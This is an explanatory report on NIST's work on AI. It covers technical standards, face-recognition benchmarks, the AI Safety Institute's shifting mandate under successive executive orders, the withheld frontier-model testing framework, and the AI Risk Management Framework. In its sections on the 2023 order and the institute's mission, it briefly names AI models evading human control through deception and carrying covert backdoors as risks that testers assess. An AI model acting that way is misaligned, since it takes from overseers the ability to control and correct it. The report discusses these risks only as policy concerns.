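# NIST and AI safety standards: the AI Safety Institute's mandate and the problem of measuring safety

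## What is a technical standard, and what part does NIST play in writing one?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the United States government's measurement agency. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it took its present name in 1988. It is part of the Department of Commerce and runs laboratories for physics, materials, engineering, communications and information technology. Since 2020, Congress and three administrations have also given it work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). A unit that opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute does much of that work. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI since 29 September 2026.

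NIST can measure things, publish advice and send its scientists to the committees that write standards. It is not a regulator, and it cannot license an AI model, order one off the market or fine the company that made it. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last updated on 30 September 2026, lists the agency's AI work as research and development, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and putting best practices to use. How much this work can do for safety depends partly on what a standard is, and the word has more than one meaning.

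### Standards, guidelines and regulations

In a physics laboratory, a standard is often an object or an apparatus. NIST keeps the country's reference for mass, the Kibble balance, and its reference for time, a group of atomic clocks. These references help shoppers only through a chain of comparisons. In NIST's description of the chain for mass, staff weigh a one-kilogram mass on the Kibble balance in a vacuum and compare it with a second mass, which they then use in ordinary air to adjust a very accurate scale. That scale calibrates further sets of masses. A state inspector uses one of those sets to check the scales that test other scales, so that a grocery scale weighs a pound of grapes correctly. Measurement scientists call a result traceable when somebody has documented every link in the chain. AI has no such chain, because no laboratory holds a reference model of known safety against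 which a company could check its own.

A documentary standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing or measuring something, so that different parties do it alike. For example, the 802.11 series from the engineering society IEEE fixes the radio frequencies for Wi-Fi equipment. According to NIST's *Documentary Standards*, the agency issues few of these standards itself. The Federal Information Processing Standards, for government computer systems, are an exception. IEEE's *NIST Standards* says that the law requires federal agencies to follow some NIST standards, while states, regulated industries and private firms mostly adopt them by choice.

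More often NIST publishes guidelines, meaning advice that obliges nobody. Most of its documents on AI are of this kind.

Unlike a standard, a technical regulation is binding. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs federal agencies on these matters in Circular A-119. The revised circular (OMB, 2016) uses the World Trade Organization's definition of a technical regulation, a document on product characteristics or production methods "with which compliance is mandatory". NIST writes no technical regulations for AI. But a legislature or an agency can make a voluntary standard mandatory by naming it in a binding rule, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Companies must then obey a text that a private committee drafted. They may even have to pay for a copy, since many standards bodies hold copyright in their documents and sell them.

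### Why private bodies write most American standards

Building safety shows how the work is usually divided. After the Champlain Towers South apartment block in Surfside, Florida, collapsed in 2021, NIST sent engineers to find out why. The agency investigates and makes recommendations, but it does not write the building code. Private groups such as the International Code Council may turn the recommendations into model codes, which gain legal force only when a state or city adopts them.

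Congress put this preference for private drafting into law with the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. The act requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of standards made specially for government, both in buying and in regulating, unless doing so would conflict with other law or be "otherwise impractical". An agency that uses a government standard instead must send its reasons to OMB through NIST. The act also made NIST the coordinator of conformity assessment, which means checking whether products meet standards.

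The exceptions are broad. OMB counts a standard as impractical if using it would fail to serve the agency's needs, be ineffectual, or impose more burdens than another standard. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency may use some other standard or write its own, so a shortage of finished AI standards does not by itself stop a regulator from acting. OMB also leaves each agency to decide how much risk is acceptable.

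Nor does every industry club count as a consensus body. OMB asks for five attributes:

- openness to interested parties
- balance, so that no single interest dominates
- due process, including time to review drafts and a fair way to resolve conflicting views
- an appeals process
- consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement "but not necessarily unanimity"

Balance is probably the hardest of these to achieve for AI, because a small number of companies hold much of the expertise. OMB tells agencies to look at barriers such as membership fees, which can keep out small firms and public interest groups.

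### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, follows a fairly typical procedure. A member proposes a new standard, and the relevant committee votes on whether to take it up; enough countries must also promise to provide experts. A working group then writes a draft and revises it, often several times, in response to committee members' comments. All the national members then vote on the draft in a twelve-week ballot. The draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If the comments lead to technical changes, members have another eight weeks to vote yes or no on a final draft. The process usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. ISO then reviews the standard at least every five years and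 confirms, revises or withdraws it.

Writing a standard is slow and fussy work. In an account that NIST published, one of its researchers recalls their first standards meeting, held in 2006 on laser instruments for measuring length, as "mind-numbingly boring". People argued passionately over the tense of a verb and the definition of a term. Such details matter because a standard works only if strangers read it the same way, and the definition of a term can decide which products pass. NIST counts nearly 570 of its technical staff as participants in more than 300 standards organisations. NIST's own texts sometimes lead to standards too. Its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guideline, became the basis of an international one.

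A NIST guideline goes through a shorter process. Staff gather views, often through a public request for information or a workshop, and post an initial public draft. Anyone may comment, commonly for 30 to 60 days. NIST then revises the text, sometimes issues a second draft, and publishes a final version. NIST alone decides what goes in, so it can move faster than a committee, but no company or country has voted for the result.

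Some documents stay in draft for years. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) was still a draft open for comment in its sixteenth edition, almost three years after the first.

### What a standard can require, and who checks

Suppose an airport wants gates that compare a traveller's face with a passport photo. It could require the supplier to follow a process, such as testing every software update before installing it. It could require a management system, with a written policy, named people in charge, regular internal audits and a routine for fixing the problems found. It could set a performance level, such as letting through no more than one impostor in 100,000. And it could specify a test method: which photographs to use, how many comparisons to run and how to count the errors.

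A supplier could meet the process and management-system requirements and still sell a bad gate. The performance level applies to the gate itself, but it means little until a test method specifies how to measure it. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible, because they state the required result without prescribing how to achieve it. It also expects "primarily empirical" measurement and testing standards to need less scrutiny than standards based on less objective factors. Much of the difficulty with AI safety is that few of its requirements are empirical in that sense.

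Conformity assessment covers every way of demonstrating that a product, process, system, person or organisation fulfils a requirement. Most simply, the supplier declares that its own product complies. A laboratory may test the product, or an inspector may examine it. In certification, an independent body examines the evidence and vouches for the result in writing. An accreditor checks that the laboratory or certifier is competent, and NIST runs an accreditation programme for laboratories. OMB does not favour any of these forms and lets each agency choose, so a product described as "compliant" may have passed an outside audit or may have only its supplier's declaration.

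### A property NIST can measure: face recognition

For years NIST has tested face recognition software from companies and universities around the world. Patrick Grother, the NIST computer scientist who runs the tests, explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can express an algorithm's accuracy. An algorithm can make two kinds of error, and reducing one can increase the other.

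Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, sets out the mechanism. The software turns each of two photographs into a string of numbers and compares the strings, which yields a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, T, the system declares that both photographs show the same person. Two error rates follow:

- False match rate at T = comparisons of different people that score T or higher ÷ all comparisons of different people
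- False non-match rate at T = comparisons of the same person that score below T ÷ all comparisons of the same person

In one of Grother's illustrations, a search through a gallery of photographs gives its two best candidates scores of 3.142 and 2.998. A threshold of 3.0 keeps only the first, while a threshold of 2.9 keeps both. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more legitimate users. Where to set it is a policy decision for whoever runs the system, which the tests cannot settle. A phone owner and a border agency may reasonably choose differently.

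NIST compares face recognition algorithms by fixing the rate of false matches and measuring how many true matches each algorithm misses. Neurotechnology, a vendor with its own algorithm in the tests, restated the results as of 19 October 2026 in *FRTE 1:1 Verification*. One test compares good visa portraits with webcam pictures from border crossings, allowing one false match in a million. The best algorithm missed 0.14% of true matches and the median one missed 0.78%. A harder test compares border pictures with images from unattended kiosks, where heads tilt downwards and the camera cuts off part of some faces. The best algorithm missed 3.34% and the median one missed 13.17%, even though this test allowed one false match in 100,000. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the test conditions.

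Error rates also depend on who is in the photographs. Grother shows results for one algorithm at a single threshold with a nominal false match rate of 0.00003, about 1 in 33,000. When men aged 20 to 35 were compared with others from the same part of the world, the actual rate ranged from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550 depending on the region, a fifteenfold spread. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that such differences arise even with excellent photographs, and that one possible cause is training data with too few faces from some groups. Poor lighting and badly aimed cameras mainly cause missed matches instead. In 2019, NIST studied nearly 200 algorithms and found that most differed in accuracy between demographic groups.

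NIST can produce figures this exact partly because every comparison has a right answer, which is whether the photographs show one person or two. That answer also has to be recorded correctly. In 2019 NIST replaced its collection of police mugshots with one whose identity labels were much more reliable, and Grother and colleagues reported that measured false non-match rates dropped substantially. Some of the errors previously attributed to the software had been caused by wrong labels.

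NIST also keeps the test photographs private. Developers submit finished software and NIST runs it, so nobody can train an algorithm on those photographs. The procedure is repeatable, since NIST uses the same images and counting rules for each new submission.

Even so, Grother describes the tests as neither certification nor a purchasing decision. They measure an algorithm, which is only one part of a working system. Grother's examples include Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, who were both misidentified and arrested. In a police investigation, the software proposes candidates and a person decides among them, so the system's error rate depends on both.

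AI researchers have their own terms for this kind of work. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, tends to do or will do under pressure from a determined user. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models; NIST's face tests are benchmarks. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. For example, they might submit a passport photo that blends two faces to see whether both people can travel on it. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour, such as training a chatbot to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers.

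## What has NIST been told to do about AI, and does it have the means?

Congress gave NIST its first large task on AI in a law. Presidents and commerce secretaries have set most of the others through executive orders (written instructions to federal agencies), plans and announcements. Only Congress can repeal a law, but a president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office, as Donald Trump did in 2025. NIST's testing of frontier models is based almost entirely on orders and plans.

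### The 2020 act and the 2023 order

Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 as part of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021. The act directs NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, but that duty does not require NIST to test AI models. NIST published the first version of the framework in January 2023. The act also defines AI in law, and Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reprints the definition. Roughly, AI is a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. This definition covers face recognition gates as well as chatbots.

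President Joe Biden gave NIST more specific work on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) allowed 270 days, until late July 2024, for these tasks:

- a companion to the risk framework for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video
- a companion to NIST's guide to secure software development, covering generative AI and the most powerful models
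- guidance and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities that could cause harm, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity
- guidelines to help developers red-team their models
- test environments, with help from the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation

The red-teaming guidelines were aimed especially at "dual-use foundation models". A model counted as one if it was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and performed at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria counted even if it had safeguards.

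Section 4.1 assigned all this to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, and did not mention a new institute. The Commerce Department set one up inside NIST in November 2023, days after Biden signed the order, and called it the US AI Safety Institute. Because the department had created the institute without an act of Congress, it could later rename the institute and rewrite its mission without one. In 2024, committees in both chambers approved bills to establish the institute in law: the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. Neither passed before that Congress ended. Any similar bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

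NIST also brought companies, universities and nonprofits together in a consortium. The consortium had more than 290 members by March 2026, according to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee. Members join through a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and outside organisations work on a problem together. The institute has separate agreements with groups such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research organisation RAND. Such agreements give the institute access to private benchmarks and to company data on how AI is spreading. In March NIST was planning a "re-envisioned" consortium.

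### A new name and a different mission

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended its instructions but did not by itself withdraw anything NIST had already published. Three days later, Order 14179 required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. It also called for an action plan within 180 days.

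In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the centre would stay within the agency and serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. By 12 October 2026, soon after the government switched to the term "super intelligence", Reuters was using the unit's present name, abbreviated to CAISSI. The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the June 2025 wording, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the important change of mission came in 2025.

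The wording shows a change of purpose, even though an order to the whole government and one small unit's mission statement are different kinds of document.

| Subject | Order 14110 (2023) | The institute's mission (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | Security of commercial systems; voluntary standards |
| Examples of risk | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
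| Foreign models | No separate NIST task in section 4.1 | Evaluate adversaries' systems for capability, backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other governments | Work with allies on common approaches to risk | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

The 2023 order had already asked for benchmarks on cybersecurity and biosecurity, so national security testing predates the new mission. The mission adds a focus on adversaries' models and the diplomatic job of opposing foreign rules. That job can conflict with measurement, because others may cite the agency's findings on how well a safeguard works to support a foreign regulation it has been told to oppose.

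The 2023 order treated a model's ability to evade human control as a danger regardless of who made the model. The current mission mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems. Nobody has told the institute to study such behaviour in American models, though it still can, because the mission's list of "demonstrable risks" is not exhaustive. The word "demonstrable" also favours risks that testers can already show over those that researchers expect from later models.

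The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. NIST counts more than 90 recommended actions in the plan and says that over 25 of them name the agency directly. The main ones ask NIST to:

- support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models
- build and maintain evaluations related to national security
- evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate"
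- write guidelines that help federal agencies to evaluate AI systems themselves
- remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the risk framework
- help to create technical standards for high-security AI data centres
- consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark for forensic examiners
- bring together people in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture to speed up national standards and measure how much AI raises productivity
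- convene the consortium, and hold meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is older and larger than the institute, does much of the work on standards, deepfakes and the risk framework. The institute concentrates on frontier models, both American and Chinese. It also chairs a taskforce on AI and national security whose members include the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's slides, the taskforce brings in expertise from across the government for these evaluations.

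If a future president cancelled all these orders and plans, the 2020 act would still require a voluntary risk framework, and NIST would keep its general authority to do measurement research and coordinate standards. But the act does not require the institute to stay open. It also protects the framework's existence more than its content, as the instruction to delete whole subjects from the framework shows.

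### What Order 14409 gives NIST

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos, a model capable of carrying out cyberattacks, upset the administration's hands-off approach to AI. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to create, by the same deadline, a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to "covered frontier models", the order's name for models above a capability threshold. Section 3 of the order sets out how the work is divided.

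| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmarks and design the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the Secretary of War through the NSA director, and Homeland Security through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA | The White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; the Secretary of Commerce through the NIST director |
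| Determine when a model counts as "covered" | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and other War Department officials |

NIST is the government's measurement agency, but the order gives it only a small role in what is largely a measurement exercise. The lead agencies must ask for Commerce's views, which come through NIST, but they need not follow them. The order does not even list NIST among those to consult about which models are covered.

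The sentence about the NSA director is ambiguous because it refers to "such a determination" just after a passage on both setting the threshold and sharing assessments with developers. The phrase most naturally refers to setting the threshold, and whoever does that in effect decides which models are covered. But the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, describes the NSA director's power as one over when to share assessments.

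The order is narrower than some descriptions suggest. Its benchmarks concern cyber capabilities, so it does not change biological and chemical testing. Developers can choose whether to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which could be well before they release it to the public. Section 3 expressly rules out reading the order as authorising mandatory licensing or government clearance of new models.

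Order 14409 does not give the institute a part in the framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, although a Reuters report of 12 October, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, describes it as having one. The report may be right in practice, since the institute has the testing staff and the relationships with companies. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reported that some officials resented the order for directing a new group to do work the institute was already doing. The mission statement now refers to "unclassified evaluations", which suggests one possible division of labour in which the NSA runs classified cyber tests and the institute runs unclassified ones.

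### An unpublished framework

The text of the framework might settle the question, but the White House has not published it. An official told reporters on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, after several technology companies had met officials in Washington, Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that the White House had no plans to release the framework.

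Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the scheme's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. The government produced 132 pages of records in mid-September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026) described the framework as "very partly" revealed. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined on 30 October to release the key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

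The government did have to describe the records it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small site that covers AI disputes, describes the resulting index, which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. One of these was a letter from the Commerce Department. Officials had therefore begun clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework.

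The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for national security information. In August The Next Web (2026) had reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Either that report was mistaken or officials have since taken a stricter view. Until a court rules or someone releases the seven pages, outsiders cannot tell what NIST's consultation involved or whether the institute has a formal role.

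### Ten million dollars and an acting director

The institute receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The AP says this is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which would make the British figure roughly $80 million. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million covers 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

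The institute can stretch this money with outside help. Developers give it access to their models, other agencies lend experts through the taskforce, and research groups share benchmarks. The slides also describe agreements under which companies waive their terms of service so that government testers can try to break a model's safeguards. But this help depends on goodwill, and much of it comes from the companies whose models the institute tests. Relying on borrowed access would make it hard to run a large, repeatable testing programme like the one NIST has for face recognition.

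NIST has also had trouble filling posts. When it presented its leadership changes in June 2025, six of the seven officials on the list held acting positions, including the head of the office that coordinates standards. The NIST director was also acting. In March 2026 the agency asked its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster. The AP reported in November that the institute had lost staff.

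Two directors have left the institute in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and the Wall Street Journal reported that some officials saw it the same way. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* quoted a Commerce official as saying that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. But in a letter to the department, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both directors, and asked for the reasons (Khanna, 2026).

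Arvind Raman had been NIST's director only since 30 June when the department also made Raman the institute's acting director. The department said then that it expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November. Someone who runs all of NIST can lead the institute only part-time, and an acting director may find it harder to resist pressure from above.

Authority over the institute has been moving towards the White House. The Reuters report of 12 October, citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior institute officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the institute about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

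The AP reported more cautiously in November that, according to two former officials, institute staff had received requests to report informally to a White House office. The institute formally remains part of NIST. No statute makes it independent or protects its director from removal, although the AP calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department.

Cairncross lost the job of National Cyber Director in November, and a White House official told MeriTalk on 23 November that Jay Clayton would fill it for the time being (*Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). Clayton also chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force and is Director of National Intelligence, so if the reporting line is unchanged, the country's top intelligence official now helps to supervise a civilian testing unit.

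### The halt on publishing

The institute's freedom to publish has narrowed over the same months. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for testing before release. Six days later the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had ordered the announcement's removal while they finished the executive order.

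In June, about a week after Trump signed Order 14409, the Journal reported that officials including Cairncross had told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The institute kept testing models and sharing its work within the government. On 30 June, Budd's office (2026) released a letter urging Cairncross and Kratsios to let the institute publish again. Budd argued that the institute's research helps American companies build better models and benchmarks.

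The institute published at least one assessment after the instruction. It covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June and that anyone can download. In late November the assessment was still listed among the news on the institute's web page. The halt may have applied mainly to American companies' models. Evaluating a downloadable Chinese model requires no secrets from an American company, and the Action Plan asks NIST to publish some evaluations of Chinese models.

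But that cannot be the whole explanation. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna complained that the institute was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content, although the plan calls for publication on that subject. In November the AP reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research altogether. Officials most likely allowed an exception for GLM-5.2 without then giving general permission to publish. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute.

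There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. Attackers can learn which model to use from a public report that it is unusually good at breaking into computers, perhaps before defenders have fixed the flaws it can exploit. Developers can train a model on published test questions, which makes its score meaningless. Companies may also refuse to share an unreleased model if the results could reach competitors. In the lawsuit, the government also said that its lists of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists, and that releasing the records could gravely damage national security.

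Critics object mainly to the extent of the secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the AP that treating model safety as a national security matter makes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights lower priorities. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that officials can use an unpublished process to favour some companies and punish others. The group notes that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that refused certain uses of their technology. Other critics told the AP that the institute might soften or bury findings to please the industry. No published evidence shows that it has, but outsiders could hardly detect this if the findings stayed secret.

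The AP reported that some people think a closer link to the White House could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money, both of which it lacks. Even an independent civilian unit has little influence if nobody consults it. OpenAI has instead asked for a stronger CAISI with more resources. The company may value the institute's expertise, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer a familiar civilian tester to security agencies that might delay a release.

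The case for secrecy is persuasive for test questions and for details of attacks that still work, but much weaker for the legal basis of a voluntary scheme or the results of testing a model that anyone can already download. In many of its assessments, the institute could keep the sensitive material private and still publish how it tested a model and roughly what it found, as NIST does with its face recognition tests. Unless it publishes at least that much, other laboratories cannot check or build on its methods, and NIST has no public record from which to develop a standard.

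## What does NIST's AI Risk Management Framework ask an organisation to do?

In January 2023 NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, as Congress had directed in the 2020 act. It is a voluntary guideline for organisations in any industry that design, build, buy or use AI. Some state laws cite it, but it sets no test or score for products to meet. An organisation that follows it ends up with policies, people in charge, test results and a record of what it decided about each AI system.

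### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, but gives no formula for combining them. A hospital chatbot that gives patients the wrong visiting hours every day may pose less risk than one that fails to recognise a heart attack once a year. A chatbot can also harm people who never use it, such as a patient whose relative asks it for advice.

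The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The questions in the right-hand column show how they might apply to the hospital.

| Characteristic | Rough meaning | A question for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does its intended job and keeps doing it | Are the answers correct for the questions patients really send? |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Does it direct a patient with chest pain to emergency care? |
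| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, and recovers from them | Can an outsider trick it into revealing another patient's messages? |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system, and somebody answers for its results | Do patients know that they are talking to software? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it reached an output and what the output means | Can a nurse see which leaflet an answer came from? |
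| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity | Does the vendor keep the conversations? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with discrimination and other harmful bias | Does it work as well in Spanish as in English? |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, because a chatbot that gives wrong answers is useless even if it protects privacy. Some of the characteristics can conflict. A log of every conversation would help the hospital investigate mistakes, but it would also make a data breach worse. The hospital can measure how large such a trade-off is, but according to NIST, measurement cannot determine what to do about it, because that depends on the values at stake.

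### One chatbot, four functions

The second half of the framework groups the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. They contain 72 subcategories, each a sentence or two describing a result to achieve. Govern covers the whole organisation, while the other functions apply to particular systems. NIST says that the subcategories are not a checklist and that an organisation may choose among them.

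Most users start with **Govern**. Subcategory 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems, 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about risk, and 6.2 calls for a contingency plan in case a high-risk system from another company fails. The hospital would write an AI policy and enter the chatbot in its inventory. It might make the chief medical officer responsible for the chatbot and arrange for nurses to take over if the vendor's service goes down.

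**Map** is about the setting. The hospital has to document the chatbot's intended purpose, its likely users and the laws that apply (1.1), the limits of the chatbot's knowledge and how people will oversee it (2.2), and the likelihood and size of each effect, good or bad (5.1). Staff might write a short description of permitted uses and a table of risks, which could include a row for a patient who describes a stroke in vague terms and is told to rest. The hospital should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

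Under **Measure**, the hospital tests the chatbot. Subcategory 2.3 calls for measurements under conditions similar to those of real use, and 2.11 for an evaluation of fairness and bias. Under 1.1, the organisation must also record any risk that it will not or cannot measure. Suppose staff write 1,000 questions modelled on real messages, including 200 that describe emergencies, and doctors grade the chatbot's answers. The chatbot fails to recommend urgent care in three of the 200 emergencies, or 1.5%. The hospital would file the questions, the grading rules and the results, broken down by language and age group. It might also note that it cannot measure how many patients will trust the chatbot instead of calling an ambulance.

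Under **Manage**, the hospital must use the results to determine whether the chatbot achieves its purpose and whether to deploy it (1.1). It can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each serious risk (1.3), and it has to document whatever risk remains (1.4). It also needs a way to switch the chatbot off (2.4) and must tell the people affected about incidents and errors (4.3). The paperwork would include a signed deployment decision, a monitoring plan and an incident log.

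The work continues after the chatbot goes live, because the vendor may replace the underlying model, and subcategory 3.2 of Manage calls for regular monitoring of pre-trained models. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Science of Safe AI*, a report on a workshop of AI researchers, argue that health care's existing statistical methods for testing treatments often suit AI poorly, because they were developed for simpler, more structured data. A model may also change as new patient data arrives, and each new patient may differ from those in the training data.

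### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The framework does not specify whether three missed emergencies in 200 are too many. NIST states that the framework can help an organisation rank its risks, but "it does not prescribe risk tolerance", which is an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its aims. The organisation should follow any limits that law or professional rules already set. Where none exist, it should define reasonable ones itself.

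Suppose two hospitals buy the same chatbot and get the same test results. Each expects about 40 emergency messages a month, so a chatbot that misses 1.5% of them would miss about seven a year. The first hospital has nobody to answer patients at night. It judges that the chatbot will help more people than it harms, adds a prominent warning and lets the chatbot answer every question. The second hospital limits the chatbot to appointments and sends anything about symptoms to a nurse. Both have named an executive, tested the product, recorded the remaining risk and explained their decision. Both can truthfully say that they follow the framework, even though the first hospital exposes its patients to a danger that the second avoids.

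Even Measure 2.6, the subcategory that sounds most like a safety requirement, depends on how much risk the organisation will accept. The organisation must demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed "the risk tolerance", so a hospital that tolerates more risk has less to demonstrate. NIST does say that development and deployment should stop when the risk is unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present. In less extreme cases, the organisation decides which risks are acceptable.

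The hospitals could also disagree about the measurements. NIST acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness. It warns that laboratory results may differ from results in real use, that a vendor may not disclose how it measured risk, and that people can game a metric. It also recommends comparing AI with the people whose work it would support or replace. If nurses on an earlier telephone line missed 3% of emergencies, the chatbot's 1.5% would look good, but few hospitals are likely to know the nurses' rate. NIST adds that failure to measure a risk does not mean that a system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk".

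A plausible metric can also hide the harm its designers want to prevent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients. It used past health care costs to estimate how ill people were. Black patients in the US spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias.

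### Profiles and the twelve risks of generative AI

An organisation or industry can adapt the framework to its own circumstances by writing a profile, though NIST supplies no template. A use-case profile applies the functions to a particular activity, such as hiring. Other profiles cover a technology or process common to many industries. An organisation can also write a profile of how it manages AI now and another of how it wants to, then plan how to close the gap. The hospital might find, for example, that it tests new software carefully but never repeats the tests after an update.

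The profile most relevant to chatbots is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), which the agency published that July to fulfil one of the tasks in Biden's 2023 order. It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- information or capabilities that help people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
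- confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts, such as the energy that models consume
- harmful bias, or homogenisation, in which outputs become too alike
- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying too much on a model or growing attached to it
- information integrity, which concerns false and misleading content
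- information security, including both attacks on models and the help that models give to attackers
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems with data, models or software from other suppliers

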